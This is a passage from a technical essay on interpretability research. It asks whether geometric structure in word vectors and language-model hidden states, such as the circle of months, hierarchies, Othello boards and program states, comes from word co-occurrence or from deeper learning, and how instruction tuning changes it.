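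$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row adds up to 2.2, so the matrix multiplies the list (1, 1, 1, 1) by 2.2. It multiplies (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It does the same to (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts spring with autumn. The remaining eigenvector is (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates of the seasons:

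| Season | Eigenvalue 2.2 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.8 | Eigenvalue 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Summer | 0.74 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0.74 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The first coordinate is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The two coordinates with eigenvalue 0.8 place the seasons a quarter-turn apart on a circle of radius 0.63, in calendar order. The last coordinate raises winter and summer a little and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Together, the four coordinates reproduce the matrix exactly. For example, the inner product of winter and spring is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5.

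The circle appears because neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones. If every pair of different seasons had an entry of 0.4, each row would still add up to 2.2, but the other three eigenvalues would all be 0.6. The seasons would then form a regular tetrahedron, with each one equally far from the other three and no calendar order.

### Months, years and maps

In the season matrix, an entry depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry. For the months, it means that January and February occur together about as often, relative to chance, as July and August do. Write $C(d)$ for the entry of two months that are $d$ months apart, and take a wave that completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying the wave by the matrix gives

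$$\sum_{j} C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}, \qquad \lambda_k = \sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by the wave only scales the wave by $\lambda_k$, so the wave is an eigenvector. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue. For each $k$ from 1 to 5, the cosine and sine together put the months on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/12}$. These waves are the Fourier modes of the calendar. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue, so the months go round once in calendar order in the most prominent plane.

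In the Wikipedia counts, co-occurrence between months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. Karkada and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the counts and used it to derive how the months should be arranged. The prediction closely resembles the months' arrangement both in word vectors from Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B. For the word vectors, they left out "May" when locating the circle because it is also a verb. They also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates followed the predicted curves.

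Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the calculation for months on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and found that the symmetry was approximate. A curve that depends only on the interval between months explained 87% of the variation in the month entries. The four largest eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Exact symmetry would make the eigenvalues in each pair equal. After a rotation to align the planes, the predicted positions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the measured ones, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

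Years don't wrap around, so the first and last years in a range have neighbours on only one side. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles. Plotting the first two against each other gives an open curve shaped like a horseshoe, and further components add ripples to it. The measured curve for word vectors has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that their co-occurrence with other years doesn't depend only on the interval between them.

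The 48 contiguous US states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the eigenvectors numerically, using a model in which the co-occurrence of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Similar patterns appear in the word vectors, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a whole text into one vector.

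Gemma's hidden states also contain patterns that have nothing to do with time or place. Gemma 2 2B reads numbers digit by digit, and 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar hidden states. For US states, its strongest pattern separates names with two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia, from the others. Karkada and colleagues omitted this pattern from the comparison. That seems reasonable, but the similarity to the map therefore holds only for the remaining patterns. The word vectors also deviate from the theory, whose derivation is simplest if $M^\star$ has no negative eigenvalues. The real matrix has about as many negative as positive eigenvalues, so the theory tends to get the absolute size of the patterns wrong, although it does much better on their shapes and relative sizes.

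### Why a linear probe can read a map

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on hidden states of Llama 2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of events. They took the results as evidence that the models build representations of space and time. The geometry that Karkada and colleagues derive explains why such a probe would also work on word vectors.

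A probe for the year computes a weighted sum of coordinates. If the coordinates are waves, the probe must approximate a straight line with a sum of waves, as a Fourier series does. In the simplest case, a sine wave with one cycle over the whole range accounts for $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance of a straight line. The wave with two cycles adds 15%, and the one with three adds 7%, so a few components are enough to estimate the year fairly well. Karkada and colleagues prove that the remaining squared error shrinks at least roughly in inverse proportion to the number of components for a one-dimensional quantity such as time, and to the square root of that number for a two-dimensional one such as position on a map.

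They tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting a probe to 60 random years and repeating the procedure 100 times. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. On the other years, the error rose sharply as the number of components approached 60, where the probe can fit its training examples perfectly. Penalizing large weights removed that rise.

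*World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines what information a probe could be using when it reads coordinates from word vectors. For many individual words, similarity to place names correlates with the places' coordinates, at up to 0.45, although none of these words states a coordinate. Removing the directions spanned by country names also harms the probe's performance more than removing those spanned by matched random words, so the probe could get much of a place's position from the place's association with a country. Success at reading coordinates is therefore compatible with either an internal map or a large set of word associations.

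### Removing the month pairs

The circle of months appears even without the counts for pairs of months. Karkada and colleagues set those entries to 0, as if months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix alone. They calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered matrix. The months still lay on a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors came close to the original entries.

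Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that influences many words at once. Here it is the time of year, $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a favourite time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,[1 + g(t - t_i)],$$

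where $g$ is highest at 0 and falls off on both sides. If two words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)],$$

where the function $K$ depends only on how far apart the two favourite times are. Translation symmetry is therefore a consequence of this model rather than an assumption.

The model also explains why deleting the month pairs has so little effect. The eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion changes only 144 entries, none larger than 2 in size, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. With enough seasonal words, the leading eigenvectors therefore barely change. The number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words can reproduce the deleted entries as zeros,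 while vectors with 1,000 dimensions can keep only the strongest patterns, including the seasonal one.

Ten strongly seasonal helper words were enough to recover the order of the twelve months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell as Karkada and colleagues added helpers, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones. Words also differ in attributes other than season, such as gender or number. In an extended version of the model, where these attributes affect co-occurrence independently of season, the seasonal eigenvectors separate from the others and the months still form a circle.

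Karkada and colleagues edited a table of word counts. They did not train a language model on text with every sentence that mentions two months removed, which would also change the counts for many other words. The result still matters for designing controls, because text without such sentences can still contain the order of the months in its other word counts. If a model trained on that text represented the months in a circle, this would not show that it had learned anything beyond co-occurrence.

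### Categories within categories

Months and places vary along a continuous scale, but many words belong to nested categories. For example, an owl is a bird, and a bird is an animal. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the method to these relations. It uses WordNet, a database that links English nouns to more general ones, and defines the distance between two words as the number of links between them.

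Their assumption is that co-occurrence relative to chance depends on this distance, apart from random fluctuation. In Wikipedia, the average entry of $M^\star$ does fall with distance, roughly as

$$f(\text{dist}) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,\text{dist}}.$$

In this fit, words one link apart occur together on average about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance, words two links apart about 1.2 times as often, and words three links apart hardly more often than chance.

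The main theorem covers trees in which every word above the bottom level has exactly two more-specific words directly below it. In one such tree, "organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". Swapping "flower" with "tree", or the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch, leaves the set of distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each eigenvector either has the same value for all words at a given level or contrasts the two branches below a particular word.

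Nava and Wyart prove that, if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance, the largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector whose entries all have the same sign. They also prove that the strongest contrast between two large branches has an eigenvalue at least as large as the strongest contrast between two smaller ones. In the seven-word example, the fitted curve gives eigenvalues of about 3.5 for the same-sign eigenvector, 2.7 for the contrast between plants and animals, and 1.8 each for the contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish. The leading components therefore separate the words first into plants and animals, then into the smaller groups.

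For the test, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees under each of the 21 words with enough suitable descendants. They compared the $k$ leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts, $V_k$, with the measured ones, $U_k$, using

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_k^\top V_k\|_F^2.$$

This measure is 1 if the two sets span the same space and averages $k/15$ if they are unrelated. Word2vec-style vectors and vectors from Gemma 2B both matched the theory better than vectors with shuffled labels. They also beat a stricter control that shuffles words only within each tree, so the match depends on more than which words are in the tree. With seven-word trees, 144 words qualified as starting points, and the match was better than the stricter control for most of them.

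The Gemma vectors in this test come from the model's output table, not its hidden states. The model uses this table to turn its last hidden state into a score for each token, so every token has one fixed vector, much as in word2vec. Nava and Wyart also tried hidden states from the middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama 3.2 1B. The match was much weaker than for the output table, but still better than both controls. They gave the models each word on its own and did not try other layers, which may explain some of the weakness. So far, the evidence for this geometry is much better for the output table than for hidden states.

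Nava and Wyart's explanation revises one by Park and others, who attributed the geometry of categories to the function that directions serve in a model. Park and others expected the step from a category to its subcategory to be perpendicular to the direction for the category itself. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same pattern in vectors calculated from the fitted curve alone. They conclude that the organisation may be useful for function "but is not driven by it". The experiment shows that the pattern can arise without serving any function, but training a language model might still strengthen or preserve the pattern because it helps prediction.

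### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues generalise the result for months to any group of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements of the words that leaves their co-occurrence unchanged. The group determines which shapes are possible, and the co-occurrence counts determine which of these are prominent. One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, where the rearrangements are transposition and inversion. Averaging $M^\star$ over these rearrangements keeps 82% of its variation. The most prominent plane of the chord vectors shows the circle of fifths from music theory, and the predicted positions have an average cosine of 0.98 with the measured ones.

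In earlier work by Berdnikov and Liokumovich, language models prompted about the positions of 188 stars and constellations represented them on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory also predicts a series of finer patterns, called spherical harmonics. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in roughly the predicted order in five of seven models. GPT-OSS-120B was the clearest exception. In Mistral Large 2, the angle explained 49% of the variation in similarity between hidden states.

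This test uses similarities between hidden states instead of co-occurrence counts, so it shows that the hidden states have the symmetry, but not that the symmetry comes from word counts. Storan and colleagues tested counts from four astronomy books, and the calculated positions had an average cosine of 0.55 with the true ones, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some agreement is unsurprising, because they had chosen these four from 24 books whose co-occurrences they had compared with positions in the sky, keeping the ones that matched. Their simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a match as close as Mistral's. A large model could plausibly have been trained on that much, but nobody has measured it.

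### From word vectors to language models

The proofs apply to word vectors because they depend on training that approximately factorises $M^\star$. No comparable theorem exists for a Transformer trained on next-token prediction, and Storan and colleagues say that applying their theorems to hidden states rests on an empirical premise. There are some reasons to expect the result to carry over. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complex ones. A perfect next-token predictor would also have to reproduce the frequencies of word pairs, since these follow from the probabilities of whole texts. But this constrains only the model's outputs, which many different arrangements of hidden states could produce.

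The shape of the geometry also doesn't establish its source, because the derivation for months uses only the facts that similarity depends on the interval between months and is greatest for neighbours. A system that learned about the months from long descriptions of the weather, or from photographs of trees, could meet both conditions and have the same circle. Finding the circle in Gemma therefore fits the co-occurrence account, but it would also fit most rival accounts. There is strong evidence that pair counts are sufficient for a circle, but weaker evidence that they are the reason a language model has one. A more direct test would change the relevant counts in a language model's training text and check whether its geometry changes as predicted.

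The results are more informative about instruction tuning. Karkada and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 2 2B, and Nava and Wyart used the base versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. EmbeddingGemma is specialised for producing text vectors, so it is neither an ordinary base model nor a chat model. Developers released at least two of the seven models in the night sky study, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-120B, only in tuned form.

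The circle of months exists before instruction tuning, so tuning does not create it. A base model may have seen instructions during pretraining, as Xu suggests for Qwen, but the circle can form without them, since it also appears in word vectors built only from counts in Wikipedia. Finding such a circle in a chat model is therefore no evidence that tuning put it there. None of these studies compares the same model before and after tuning, so tuning may still make the circle clearer or distort it.

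### Statistics that carry the season

The circle of months is semantic structure even if it comes from co-occurrence counts. In the latent-variable model, the counts have their pattern because word use varies with the time of year. For example, people mention skiing with December because many of them ski then. Gemma's grouping of states with two-token names is a better example of non-semantic structure, since it depends on how the tokenizer splits the names and not on anything about the states.

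Because word co-occurrence can produce the circle of months, the circle alone can't show that a language model understands the calendar. A table of vectors calculated from Wikipedia counts has the same circle, but it can't by itself work out which month comes five months after November, because it only stores the vectors. This doesn't show that language models lack understanding, since a model may do much more with its vectors than store them.

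Karkada and colleagues draw a more generous conclusion from the same kind of result. Language models arrange colours on a wheel, which Karkada and colleagues call "a form of perceptual grounding" in models trained only on text. The wheel does match relations that people can see between colours. But if word counts are enough to produce it, a system could have it without ever having had to tell one colour from another, and many philosophers would say grounding requires more than that.

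It is also unclear how far co-occurrence counts can explain a language model's geometry. Months, years and chords are favourable cases, because researchers chose them for their regular structure. For the common nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues studied, FastText matched the hidden states much less closely than other language models did. The gap may partly reflect the choice of FastText, which is only one set of word vectors and was trained on different text. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the close match for months extends to the whole vocabulary.

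## Checking for structure that word pairs cannot supply

Vectors calculated from pair counts can't separate two senses of a word, and their sum over a sentence is the same regardless of word order. Text whose meaning depends on an ambiguous word or on word order can therefore show whether a model has structure beyond what pair counts supply. The strictest test uses a fact that depends on several words at once and can't be inferred from any pair of them.

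Suppose a staircase light has a switch in the hall and another on the landing, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. A made-up corpus contains four kinds of record, all equally common:

| Hall switch | Landing switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| up | up | dark |
| up | down | lit |
| down | up | lit |
| down | down | dark |

Each switch setting occurs with "lit" exactly as often as with "dark". Pair counts therefore give the two words equal probability, for a loss of 0.69 per prediction, while a model that combines the two settings can reduce the loss to 0. A linear probe on the sum of the word vectors also fails, whatever the vectors are. Its scores for the two lit records always add up to the same total as its scores for the two dark ones, so it can't separate the lit records from the dark ones. If a linear probe finds the light in a trained model's hidden states but not in those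 of a network with random weights, the layers must have learned to combine the switches during training.

Ordinary text is rarely so tidy. Researchers have mostly used either ambiguous words or small invented worlds.

### "May" among the months

Karkada and colleagues left out the ambiguous "May" when they located the circle of months in word vectors, but they also examined how Gemma 2 2B represents it. When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" stayed off the circle through all the layers. When the prompt was "The month of the year is" followed by the name, this distortion faded from layer to layer.

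The words before the month's name are the same in all twelve prompts. If the layers mixed those words into the final hidden state in fixed proportions, they would add the same vector to every month, and "May" would stay as far from the circle as before. So the effect of the context must depend on which month follows it, and fixed vectors built from pair counts cannot produce such an effect.

But this result covers only one word in one sentence, and the plots given as evidence don't measure how far "May" moved. A crude rule would also produce it, such as shifting "May" towards its calendar sense whenever "month" is nearby. That rule needs two words to interact, but it doesn't need word order or much understanding of the sentence.

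### Average attention and particular contexts

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far such order-free rules can go. They first asked how the average hidden state of each token changes from layer to layer. For one attention head, their estimate of what the head adds to token $s$ is

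$$\hat{z}_s = \sum_t P_{st}\, v(c_t),$$

where $P_{st}$ is the average attention that $s$ pays to token $t$ over a corpus, $c_t$ is the average hidden state of $t$ at that layer, and $v(c_t)$ is what the head would copy from it. Starting from the input vectors, they applied this rule layer by layer together with the model's own feedforward networks, without running any text through the model. They then compared the predicted averages for the 1,000 most frequent tokens with the real ones. The table gives the cosine after centring, averaged over the layers.

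| What replaces attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| Nothing (each token on its own) | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

In GPT-2 and Gemma, co-occurrence does better than no context by less than 0.04, and clearly worse than measured attention. Adler and colleagues attribute the poor Qwen figure to a numerical instability in the first layer. So word counts don't fully account even for the average hidden states, although they come fairly close in two of the models.

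An average over a corpus can't show what happens in one sentence, so the second experiment used the tokens actually present. Adler and colleagues divided each head's attention among those tokens in proportion to the usual attention between them, and copied each token's average contribution. The result doesn't depend on word order or on any particular sense that the context has given a token. They replaced every head's real output with this result in Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, at 19 points during training.

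Through about the first 100 training steps, the replacement changed the loss by only a few thousandths, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3. What the models had learned by then did not depend on word order. From about step 128 the difference in loss grew, and it rose steeply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The timing was the same at all three model sizes. By the end of training the larger models had a lower loss, but with the replacement in place the three sizes did about equally well, so the benefit of size came from computation specific to the context.

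The experiment replaced attention only for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which make up 65% of positions. More importantly, the gap measures any use of context, including copying a repeated phone number, which requires order but no meaning. The results show that next-token prediction teaches a network much more than word pairs quite early in training, but they don't show how much of this is semantic.

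### From predictions to concepts

There is a theoretical argument that some of it should be. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from the assumption that hidden concepts generate text. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ the next token and $c$ a joint setting of all the concepts, such as "French, about sport, plural". Then

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c)\, p(y \mid c).$$

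The concepts take discrete values and may depend on one another in any way. Different combinations of values may also produce the same text, a case that earlier theorems of this kind excluded.

The model predicts the next token from its last hidden state $f(x)$ and a fixed output vector $g(y)$ for each token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}.$$

Liu and colleagues assume that training has made these probabilities exactly right. By Bayes' rule, $p(y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c) / p(c \mid x, y)$ for any setting $c$ that is possible given $x$ and $y$. Taking logarithms and averaging over the settings, with weights $p(c \mid y)$, gives

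$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid y) \log p(c \mid x) + b_y - h_y(x).$$

Here $b_y$ does not depend on the context, and $h_y(x)$ is the weighted average of $\log p(c \mid x, y)$. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token $y_0$ removes the denominator of the prediction formula. Repeating this for as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions gives a set of linear equations, and solving them gives

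$$f(x) = A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b - r(x).$$

The list in brackets contains the log posterior of every setting, which is the logarithm of that setting's probability given the context. If the remainder $r(x)$ is small, the last hidden state is a linear function of these log posteriors. Two contexts that differ only in one yes-or-no concept then have hidden states that differ along a single direction. This would explain why difference-in-means directions, steering and linear probes work as well as they do.

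The solution exists only if the output vectors are diverse enough that the differences $g(y_j) - g(y_0)$ point in independent directions. This is a mild condition, since a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions.

The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference version of *I Predict Therefore I Am* describes the linear transformation as invertible. If that refers to the whole of $A$, it can't be right for real models. Just 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million joint settings, and $A$ has to map one number for each setting into a few thousand dimensions, which loses a good deal of information. In particular, two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must have the same last hidden state, however much they differ in meaning. Under these assumptions, next-token prediction preserves a concept in the last layer only to the extent that the concept affects the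 next token.

### How well real text fits the assumptions

The formula for $p(x, y)$ implies that once the concepts are fixed, the next token does not depend on the exact wording of the context. In real text it does. For example, the second half of a surname depends on the first half. The assumption holds if such details count as concepts, but then a person would not recognise many of the concepts.

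The remainder is a bigger problem. It is small if each token in the derivation meets two conditions. Taken alone, the token must point to nearly the same concepts as the reference token. After a given context, seeing it instead of the reference token must barely change the probabilities of the concepts. Liu and colleagues defend these conditions by arguing that a token usually reflects only a few concepts, while each concept can produce many tokens.

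Bayes' rule shows what the second condition costs:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x, y_0)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{p(y_0 \mid c)} - \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)}.$$

If the left side is close to 0 for every setting $c$, then the odds between the two tokens are about the same whatever the concepts are, and so about the same in every context. But $f(x)$ is found by solving equations built from these odds, so the assumption that shrinks the error also tends to shrink the dependence on context that the theorem was supposed to explain. For example, "the" and "le" fail the condition because they are strong evidence of whether a text is English or French. Liu and colleagues intend the condition only for the settings relevant to a given text, which softens the problem, but I would want to see the error compared with the size of the signal before relying on the approximation.

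For their own check, Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each of 27 concepts, including gender, plural and English versus French, and rescaled the 27 outputs to add up to 1. The error terms were small when measured on these outputs. However, the theorem is about the distribution over all 134 million joint settings of the concepts, and the 27 outputs are a poor substitute for it. Liu and colleagues call them a practical proxy and concede that rigorous verification is hard.

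They also tested whether the direction for a concept lines up with the probe for that concept and not with the probes for others, as the theorem implies. This held approximately in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. For Pythia and Llama 2, they repeated the test using half of the word pairs for the directions and the other half for the probes, with shuffled labels as a baseline. But word vectors built from co-occurrence also have concept directions (king and queen differ in much the same way as man and woman), so the test can't distinguish the theorem from the simpler account.

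The theorem also covers only the last layer, whereas much of the geometry that researchers report, including Hollowell's emotion vectors, comes from earlier layers. It is mainly useful for showing what form semantic structure could take in a good predictor, and that the derivation does not depend on instructions. It is far from guaranteeing that real models have that structure.

### A board that never appears in the data

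An invented world avoids the problem of unknown concepts, because the researchers know its hidden state exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. A disc can change colour many times, so its colour depends on the sequence of moves and not just on which squares the players have used.

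Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer Transformer on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, the other from about 110,000 championship games. The top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the version trained on championship games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization doesn't explain the low error rate on random games, because a model trained on random games without one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of only 0.02% on games that began with that move.

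They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best error rates over the eight layers were:

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe with a hidden layer can compute some of the board state itself, but here the same probe gained almost nothing on a network with random weights. Training must therefore have changed the network in a way that allowed the probe to recover the board state.

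The linear probes failed because of the labels they were trained to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same model and found that it represents the board linearly, encoding whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To tell whether a disc is black or white, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong description of the property.

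Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one, and then let the model continue. They compared its top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive because the training games contained no such positions.

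This is strong evidence that next-token prediction alone can produce a structure that word pairs cannot supply, and that the model uses it. But random play is a favourable setting, because only the board determines which moves can come next, whereas a sentence has many causes, most of which only slightly affect the next word. The board was much harder to read from the championship model, whose training data were closer to language in this respect. That model also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

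### Running a program

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) studied code rather than games, using programs that steer a robot around a small grid. Each training text gives a few examples of the grid before and after the program runs, followed by the program itself, but never shows the grids in between. As next-token training progressed, a probe could read these intermediate grids from the model's hidden states with increasing accuracy.

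The hidden states might only list the commands, leaving the probe to learn what they do. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands meant, so that an instruction to turn left might now mean turning right. They worked out the intermediate grids under the new meanings and trained a fresh probe on the same hidden states. If the original probe had learned the meanings itself, the new probe should have learned the new ones just as easily. It did worse, which suggests that the model had already interpreted the commands in their original sense. This is a better control than random labels because the altered task is just as orderly as the real one.

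### Accurate moves, incoherent maps

A model can predict well and still represent its world incoherently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) proposed two tests for worlds with definite states. A model should accept the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and should accept different continuations after two that lead to different states. Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan nearly always proposed legal turns, but they did badly on both tests, and the street map that best fitted their routes contained streets that could not exist. Many of their routes failed when they were forced to take detours. In Othello, a model trained on random games was coherent by these tests, but one trained on championship games was not.

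Next-token accuracy is a weak test of structure. If errors were independent, a model with an illegal move rate of 5.17% would get through 60 moves without a mistake about 4% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.01% would do so over 99% of the time. A model can also predict the next token well without distinguishing every state. Many street corners allow the same turns, so a model can confuse them without getting the next token wrong, although the confusion may cause errors later in the route.

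In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the planets' paths well, but when they adapted it to predict forces, it did not apply Newton's law. When they adapted an Othello model to output boards, it sometimes produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the correct one. We would expect this error from the analysis of the last hidden state, because boards with the same legal next moves can share that state.

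Further probing doesn't fully answer this criticism. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello work to several other language models with new probing methods, which helps test whether the board representation is peculiar to one small network. But probes might recover the board from a model's activations in typical games even if the model is incoherent in unusual ones. The intervention on unreachable positions is a better reply, at least for the model trained on random games, and Vafa and colleagues' own tests of that model support the same conclusion. The two lines of work conflict less than their titles suggest, because next-token prediction can produce a coherent model of a simple world from enough varied data, but good predictions alone don't show that it has.

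### Before any instruction

The Othello model was trained without words or instructions, so instruction tuning is not necessary for structure beyond word pairs. Jin and Rinard's model is a slightly less clear case, because a specification followed by a program that meets it somewhat resembles an instruction followed by an answer. The evidence for ordinary language is weaker. Pythia's reliance on context grows during next-token training, and a base model places "May" among the months, but neither result shows structure nearly as detailed as a 64-square board. A base model may therefore have a good deal of semantic structure before instruction tuning. That structure would be fairly coherent where the training text was varied and the next word depended on the relevant distinction, and patchy elsewhere.

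## Comparing the same model before and after tuning

A base model can already have semantic structure, which tuning could leave unchanged, sharpen, rotate, partly remove or add to. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers run a base model and its tuned version on the same inputs and compare their hidden states. These comparisons have found that tuning changes fairly little about how models represent facts, truth and the size of numbers. The results for emotions are mixed, and much of the disagreement may come from the researchers' choice of layers and texts.

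### Setting up the pair

A tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so the two share a coordinate system, at least when tuning begins. Researchers can therefore take a direction from one and try it in the other. This doesn't work for two networks that started from different random weights, because they have no common coordinates.

A difference between a base model and its released chat version may not come from instruction tuning, because the chat version has usually had other post-training too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each with two tuned versions, the released chat model and one that had received only instruction tuning.

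Both models should read the same text in the same format. Plain text is fairer to the base model than a chat format, but it may hide something the tuned model does only in a chat. When an experiment needs an answer from the model, a prompt with a few worked examples is a reasonable compromise, because a base model can usually continue the pattern.

The comparison also depends on which prompts are used. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, using only the prompts that a model answers correctly. This makes sense for studying how a model succeeds. In a before-and-after comparison, however, the same rule could give each model a different set of prompts and hide the fact that one model fails more often. It would be safer to use only the prompts that both models answer correctly and to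 report how many each gets wrong.

The measure used by Gidi and colleagues could also miss changes caused by tuning. For each language, they copy the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one subject into a prompt with another, and record how far the right verb form recovers, which gives a map of the important heads. They then correlate the maps of different languages within one model, but never compare heads directly between models. Suppose the maps for two languages correlate at 0.8 both before and after tuning. The important heads could still be different after tuning, as long as they changed in the same way for both languages. Showing that the same heads matter before and after tuning requires a direct comparison, such as the one in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, where most of the strongest heads stayed the same.

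An apparent difference between a base model and its tuned version can come from the choice of layer alone. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* measured emotion vectors at all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B and found that people's ratings of arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is) correlated with the second principal component at about 0.27 in layers 22 to 26 and 0.65 in layers 27 to 34. Someone who compared layer 25 of the base version with layer 29 of a tuned version might conclude that tuning had created an arousal axis, although moving up four layers in the base version would have the same effect. Measuring every layer of both models shows whether tuning changed the structure or only moved it to a different layer.

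### One probe or two

Researchers can carry a probe over from the base model or fit a new one to the tuned model. Write $A(p, H)$ for the accuracy of probe $p$ on hidden states $H$. The useful comparison is

$$\Delta = A(p_{\text{base}}, H_{\text{tuned}}) - A(p_{\text{tuned}}, H_{\text{tuned}}).$$

If $\Delta$ is near 0 and both accuracies are high, the old direction still predicts the property after tuning. If the new probe succeeds and the old one fails, the property is still readable, but the tuned model encodes it in a different direction.

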